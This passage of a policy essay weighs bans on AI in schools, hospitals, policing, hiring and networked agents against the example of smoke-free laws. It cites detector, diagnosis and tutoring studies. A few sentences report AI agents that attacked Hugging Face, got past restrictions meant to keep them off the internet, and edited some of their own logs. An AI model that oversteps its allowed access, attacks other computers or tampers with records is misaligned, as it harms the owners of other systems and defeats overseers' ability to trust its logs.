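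The harder cases are partial use and deliberate disguise. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model produce three new versions of each of 642 academic abstracts. In one, the model only polished the original abstract, and in another it wrote a new one from the article. The researchers then put the texts through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text so that detectors will miss it.

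| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| AI polished the authors' abstract, 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| AI wrote a new abstract, 2023–25 | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer, 2023–25 | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Some researchers may have used AI to write the recent originals, so those flags are not necessarily errors. The last row is the most damaging for schools, because a student who asks a chatbot to tidy up their own essay is far more likely to be caught than one who has a chatbot write everything and then pays for a humanizer. Karr and colleagues asked their model to rewrite the prose rather than just correct the grammar, so 80% probably overstates the risk to a student who only wants punctuation checked. They also tested published abstracts, not students' essays.

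Contractor and Reyes report that Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram's error rates stayed near zero even against humanizers. The two studies used different texts, and the humanizers may have improved in between. If so, a detector can stop working without anyone at the school realising. Karr and colleagues conclude that a flag should never be the only evidence of misconduct, and teachers should also look at drafts and revision histories and ask the author to explain the work.

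### Invoices, logs and locked devices

Employers and police forces usually buy their AI, which leaves contracts and invoices that an auditor can demand. From these records, an auditor could learn that a police force had a face recognition system, but not that an officer had asked a friend in another force to run a search. The records can also omit free chatbots, or an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the employer already has.

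Logs, the automatic records of what people did with a system, give more detail. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their students a ChatGPT account and later read the conversations. They found that 29% of these students had asked the chatbot to draft text, but only 17% reported doing so. A recruitment program's log could show how many applicants it rejected, but not how much weight the recruiter gave its scores. Logs are less trustworthy when the AI can edit them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face edited a small share of the records.

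Locking or removing devices makes AI harder to use. Contractor and Reyes's experiment included, in effect, a small ban on AI in a room. Students put their phones away and worked at assigned computers while staff watched. Hardly anyone in the group forbidden to use AI used it.

The other group, which had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, then took a test that barred outside help. Students in this group were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the test's rules, perhaps because the chatbot was one click away. A week later nobody in either group had access to AI, and neither the staff nor the students reported any violations. Supervising students and controlling their computers can therefore keep AI out of a room for the hour an exam takes, but doesn't stop students from using it for homework.

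### The cost of keeping AI out of a hospital

A smoker who can't light up in a bar can do so ten minutes later, so the law causes the smoker only some discomfort. But a rule that takes away something people need itself causes harm, and it also gives them a reason to evade it and voters a reason to repeal it.

The loss could be greatest in medical diagnosis. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of an AI system called MAI-DxO, which diagnoses a simulated patient step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test, which used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A separate language model held each patient's file and revealed a finding only when the doctor or the AI asked for it. The doctor or the AI had to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when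 to settle on a diagnosis.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

At face value, the AI correctly diagnosed 47 more of every 100 hard cases than the doctors did. But a hospital would not leave such a case to one generalist with a textbook, and the study did not include teams of specialists. Letting the doctors look things up raised their score by 14 points, so the result depends heavily on what help they are allowed. The journal also chooses unusual cases with known answers, which are a poor test of how often the AI would pursue a rare disease in someone who only has a cold. A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment, which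 a simulation cannot measure. The title of the company's announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), goes well beyond what the study can support.

Other studies suggest that the advantage extends beyond this simulation. OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several kinds of diagnostic task, including real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). However, in a Harvard-led study described by HealthDay (2026), language models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diagnoses a doctor should consider along the way. Microsoft next plans to work with real patients at a Boston hospital, where researchers will test how well the system sorts people in the emergency waiting room by urgency, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially'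 like a doctor* (2026).

If only a tenth of the simulated advantage held up in real hospitals, AI would still add about five correct diagnoses per 100 hard cases, which is a lot to lose to a ban. So hospitals fail this condition even on pessimistic assumptions, and a rule that makes a doctor review the AI's conclusions looks much more sensible than one that excludes AI. The evidence doesn't transfer to therapy, though, because a therapist has to help someone over months rather than reach a single correct answer.

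### The cost of keeping it out of a school

Whether pupils lose anything by going without AI depends on how they would have used it. In their experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards, or 0.28 standard deviations (SD), a unit for comparing tests with different scoring. A week later, without AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD).

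Both figures are uncertain. The immediate gain shrinks to 0.15 SD without the students who admitted breaking the test's rules, and the later one was only borderline statistically significant. But the average across 14 other studies was 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), so a modest benefit is plausible.

The benefit seems to go to students who ask AI to explain things. Contractor and Reyes found that students who just had the chatbot write for them submitted much better essays, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI. Only 9% of the AI users worked this way, and they chose to, so other differences between students might explain the result. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that avoid this problem by choosing at random which learners to steer. In four of them, learners did better on later tests when the researchers pushed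 them to use AI as a tutor or to take their own notes.

There is also evidence of harm. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test. In another study, of Chinese secondary pupils, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, presumably by copying.

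Supervised tutoring looks safer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, in which expert human tutors checked every message an AI tutor drafted. Pupils tutored this way went on to solve 66.2% of problems on new topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. The trial was small, and Google and Eedi, which provided the AI model and the maths platform, ran it themselves. Paying an expert to check every message also reduces what a school can save by using AI.

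These studies involved teenagers and adults. They give some reason to let older students use AI tutors, but they are weak evidence about eight-year-olds, who are still learning to write a paragraph and may be more tempted to let a chatbot do it. Mayor Mamdani's complaint about missing evidence therefore still applies to younger children. For now, a ban in primary schools would probably do little harm, mainly because teachers managed without chatbots until a few years ago.

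### Five cases

The table applies the six conditions to five uses of AI. In the therapy case, a person talks to a chatbot at home. The agent is a program that can run commands on computers and access the internet.

| Condition | Therapy chatbot | Primary classroom | Police face search | Hiring filter | Agent with network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on people present | Partly: on the user, who is often alone | Yes: on pupils in the class | No: on a suspect elsewhere | No: on applicants, who may not know | No: on the owners of other computers |
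| Easy to notice | No: the conversation is private | Yes: the teacher can see the screens | Partly: logs exist, but not for informal favours | Partly: contracts reveal the software, not the weight of its score | No: developers missed some break-ins for months |
| An owner to hold liable | Partly: an app's maker, but nobody for an open-weight model | Yes: the school | Yes: the police force | Yes: the employer | Partly: a company, but not an anonymous user |
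| Stepping outside removes most of the harm | No: bad advice is as harmful anywhere | Partly: lessons are safe, homework is not | No: another force's search can lead to the same arrest | No: an outside agency can reject the same people | No: it can attack from any connected computer |
| Going without costs little | Unclear: some users have no other help | Probably: no good evidence that young pupils benefit | Partly: police have other methods but may miss suspects | Mostly: staff can read applications, but slowly | No: much of its work needs a network |
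| Product changes slowly | No: developers keep updating it | No, but a ban on all generative AI needs few updates | Partly: accuracy changes, the task does not | Partly: the software changes, the decision does not | No: it keeps gaining tools and abilities |

The conditions do not matter equally in every case, so the answers should not be added up. A rule against face searches fails three of the most important tests of a smoke-free law outright or in part, yet one well-run police department could make it work by logging every request and punishing officers who get searches done elsewhere. Similarly, employers that use hiring filters are easy to find and have the records, so a law could require them to report how applicants of each sex and race fare, without anyone having to wait for a complaint.

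The primary classroom is the closest match to a smoke-free workplace. A teacher can enforce the rule by looking around the room, and the school is accountable for it. The rule's weakness, like that of smoke-free laws, is that it doesn't apply at home.

A ban on AI therapists in clinics meets more of the conditions than the table shows for a chatbot at home, because a clinic has an owner, patient records and a licence it can lose. But the ban does the least for people who never go to a clinic, who are the most likely to rely on a chatbot.

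An AI agent on a computer network least resembles a smoke-free workplace, and a single failure there could do the most damage. A company can keep its agents off the internet, but OpenAI thought it had done so before its agents reached Hugging Face. An agent that gets past a restriction can act on thousands of computers before anyone looks at the logs.

### One chatbot, three rooms

The same chatbot can meet the conditions in one setting and fail them in another. In an exam hall it meets nearly all of them. Invigilators can see every desk, the school is responsible, and the candidates who obey the rules are in the room and have a reason to resent a cheat. Once the exam is over, a chatbot can no longer affect the result. The school loses nothing by excluding it, since the exam is meant to measure what pupils can do by themselves. Rapid progress in AI hardly matters, because a rule against all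 electronic devices also covers newer models.

That evening one of the candidates uses the chatbot for homework. No teacher is there, the parents may approve, and a detector is likely to miss an essay that has been run through a humanizer. A ban on using chatbots for homework would mostly affect pupils who are honest or careless. A teacher would do better to change the task, for example by having pupils write in class or answer questions about what they wrote.

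In a hospital, a doctor consults the same chatbot about a patient with strange symptoms. The hospital has an owner, and its computers can log each question, so the administration could enforce a ban. But the ban might lead to a wrong diagnosis, so ease of enforcement is not enough to justify it. Lawmakers may be inclined to restrict AI in hospitals and schools because rules are easy to enforce there, even where AI does more good than harm.

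### Smoking has almost no social benefit. Does that spoil the comparison?

One objection to the comparison is that smoke-free laws were an easy choice. Smoking gives smokers pleasure and relief from craving but does almost nothing for anyone else, so a useless law would have done little harm beyond making smokers go outside. A mistaken ban on AI could deprive a patient of a diagnosis or a pupil of a good tutor. Tobacco campaigners also hoped that smoking would eventually disappear, and few supporters of AI rules want that for AI.

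One reply is that the comparison concerns how rules work, not how bad the product is. Whether an inspector can notice an act, and whether people will just do it next door instead, does not depend on whether the act is worthwhile. Many towns ban cars from shopping streets even though cars are very useful, and these bans do not imply that people should stop driving.

The reply is right about enforcement, but the objection still stands because benefits affect enforcement too. The more useful a tool is, the more reason people have to evade a ban and the more reason an owner has to ignore violations. An employer who saves three recruiters' wages with a hiring filter has a stronger motive to read the law narrowly than a landlord had to tolerate a few smokers. The experience with smoking therefore probably makes limits on useful AI look easier to enforce than they are.

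The benefits of AI are also likely to grow. A primary-school ban that does pupils little harm in 2026 might do them a great deal by 2030, if somebody builds an AI tutor that works for eight-year-olds. Bans on AI therefore need a review date, unlike smoke-free laws, and New York's planned review of its school moratorium is a sensible precaution.
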